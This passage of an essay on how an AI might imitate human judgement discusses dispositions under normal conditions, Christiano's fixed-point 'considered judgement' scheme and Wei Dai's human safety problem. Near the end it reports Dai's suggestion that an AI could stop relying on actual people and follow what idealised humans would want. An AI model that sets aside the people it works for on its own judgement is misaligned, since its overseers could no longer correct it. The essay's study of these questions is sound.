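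Philosophers call fragility a disposition, and many treat colour as one too. On this view, every disposition is relative to normal conditions. A person's policy could also be a disposition. It would then be P(action | s, N), where N stands for normal conditions, and her behaviour when she is starving or rushed wouldn't change it, just as green light doesn't change a tomato's colour.

The analogy shows that a person whose conduct varies with circumstances may still have a policy. Claim (b), that her probabilities stay the same whatever the circumstances, could be false even if P(action | s, N) remained constant for years.

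But the analogy works only if we can say what N is. People agree on N for colour. We see most things in daylight and can tell most colours apart in it, so if a scarf matches a coat in the shop but not outdoors, we go by how they look outdoors. Paint makers who need more precision specify a standard lamp.

There is no such agreement about how much pressure is normal when judging character. On one view, people show what they are like when they are at ease and nobody is pushing them. Doris holds instead that virtue has to hold up when doing right is hard. Both views have some merit, but they lead to opposite judgments of the same people. Hardly any of Milgram's subjects would do serious harm if the normal condition is the one where teachers choose the shocks themselves, but most would if it is the one where an authority gives orders. The choice of normal condition therefore largely determines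 how we judge the subjects' character.

Defining normal conditions as the usual ones doesn't help, because haste is usual in a busy emergency department, and we would be back to the mix of conditions in the records. Defining them as the favourable ones is also difficult, because we would then have to say what counts as favourable.

Fragility may be a closer parallel than colour, because people can also disagree about how hard a knock an ordinary glass should survive. Manufacturers deal with this by naming the test, such as a one-metre fall onto concrete for a phone. We could likewise say that a teacher refuses when the experimenter has left the room. Such statements are much like Doris's local traits. They describe a person's definite policy for each set of conditions, but they leave open which set an imitator should assume.

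The circumstances an imitator should assume depend on its purpose. If it forecasts how someone will behave in tomorrow's meeting, it should assume the conditions of that meeting, but if it makes decisions on her behalf, it should probably assume conditions she would endorse. Her views about which conditions to endorse might also vary from day to day, though they are likely to be steadier than her close decisions, since few people would ever say that hunger should affect what they decide.

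### Christiano's fixed two days

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doesn't look for normal conditions. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he stipulates the conditions instead. He supposes that we have a very powerful algorithm for predicting what comes next in a sequence of observations, and asks how to use it to build a machine that does what he wants. It would be enough, he thinks, if the machine could find the right answer to any question, because it could then ask what it should do. He defines the right answer as his own considered judgement, which works like this:

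1. He receives a question and has a few days to answer it. He can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends.
2. He can also put any other question to an oracle, which immediately gives him his considered judgement about it.
3. That judgement is whatever he would have answered if he had gone through the same process starting from the other question.

The definition is circular, so Christiano looks for a set of answers that the process leaves unchanged. If J is the oracle and R[J] is the set of answers he would give with its help, he wants J = R[J]. At least one such J always exists, provided the oracle can answer at random. Suppose he always gave the opposite of the oracle's answer to the same question. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no would be stable, but answering yes half the time would be, because he would then also answer yes half the time. So the definition,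 like claim (b), needs probabilities, although here the randomness may come from the circularity and not from his mood.

Christiano holds himself and his surroundings fixed, so that every judgement comes from "the same two days unfolding over and over again". This specifies the same circumstances for every question, so two of his answers can't contradict each other just because he slept badly before one of them. But any quirk of those two days affects all of his answers. If he happened to be irritable, the resulting errors would no longer cancel out over many questions, and that part of his occasion noise would become bias.

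Christiano's method for building the machine also uses answers from many different days, rather than from one fixed pair of days. The predictor answers 99% of questions alone. Christiano works out answers to the other 1%, which go into the log used to train the predictor. He suggests adding sensor readings to the log to give the predictor information about its current surroundings, and warns that its predictions will be worse if his judgement depends on information it doesn't have. In practice, then, the machine would predict his answers in the circumstances of the day, or in a mix of circumstances if the sensors don't record what affects his judgement.

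He is optimistic because he thinks the details matter less once the conditions are good enough. A four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction, and an adult with only a few seconds to think would also do badly. But an adult with a few days knows to ask how to approach a question, and can break it into parts and check each one. The argument is most convincing for questions such as whether White wins a game of chess, where checking leads to a single answer. For the committee member, checking may only confirm that the two patients are nearly equal.

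Christiano also worries about how a person would react to a strange question. If the training questions were random strings, almost all of them would be meaningless. Someone who flipped 100,000 coins and found that they spelled out a sensible question about the methodology of science might suspect that something was going on, and their reaction would be hard to predict. Christiano proposes having the predictor generate training questions like those the machine will have to answer. This deals with odd questions, but a machine that consults simulated people about the future of the world could still put them in very odd circumstances.

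### Situations no one has faced

To predict what a person will do in a situation new to her, an imitator has to rely on similar situations. Her if-then signature can help only if the new situation matches one of its "ifs", and somebody has to decide whether it does.

Suppose a woman's record shows that she gives in 90% of the time when her boss insists and 10% of the time when a salesman does. In Milgram's laboratory, the experimenter resembles her boss, since he is in charge and paying her, but he also resembles the salesman, since she met him a few minutes ago and he has no power over her. The prediction is 90% or 10% depending on which resemblance we think matters. Giving them equal weight yields 50%, which doesn't tell us whether she is more likely to give in or refuse. An imitator could learn from other people which resemblances usually matter, but she may see the situation differently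 from most people.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people behave reliably in such situations. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and he sees no reason to think that human values are any different. Even an AI that tried to do what people want might give them new powers, or present them with unfamiliar choices, faster than they could mature morally. A wiki page on the idea, *Human safety problem*, quotes a comparison of a person to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

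In a discussion of his ideas, Dai gives the example of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. He asks whether it is all right to switch the game off, and whether the answer depends on saving it first, intending to restart it, or identical creatures living in another copy. He doesn't trust our gut feelings here, because they developed in response to a much narrower range of cases. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily safe either, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. An imitator of almost anyone would have to make up an answer, because the person it imitates has never had to decide such a case.

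One reply is that people can reason explicitly as well as react, so they can notice when a situation is beyond their competence. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in settings very unlike those our ancestors lived in. Another reply is that instinct protects people from dangerous reasoning, as when someone's theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people and only his gut feeling tells him that this is wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should act as checks on each other. That seems right, but it doesn't show what a person would do when the two conflict in a situation that is new to her.

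Dai's own suggestion is that an AI could aim ultimately at what idealised humans (for instance, simulated people living in familiar, safe and supportive surroundings) would want, and could learn from actual people only as a means to that end. If the actual people went wrong under new pressures, the AI could stop relying on them.

Critics answered that sheltered people may lack knowledge that only experience gives. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique until he underwent it himself. The response is that an idealised person could choose to have such experiences when she was ready. Vladimir Slepnev raised the further problem that someone living in these favourable conditions might conclude that she was in a simulation and behave differently because of it, so the conditions would themselves be a situation that no one has faced.

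Others accept that an imitator will sometimes not know what to do, and plan for that. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a machine-learning system should recognise when a situation is distinctive and then act conservatively, by asking a human for guidance or doing something known to be safe in all situations. In a research agenda for AI safety, Benjamin Plaut likewise argues that unfamiliar conditions are inevitable, and that the problems are how a system can detect them and how it should then behave.

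This works well when a safe action exists. In Milgram's laboratory, the imitator could stop. With one kidney and two patients, there is no such action, because refusing to choose would waste the kidney. The imitator could phone the committee member and ask her, but her answer would depend on whether she was rested or in a hurry when it called.
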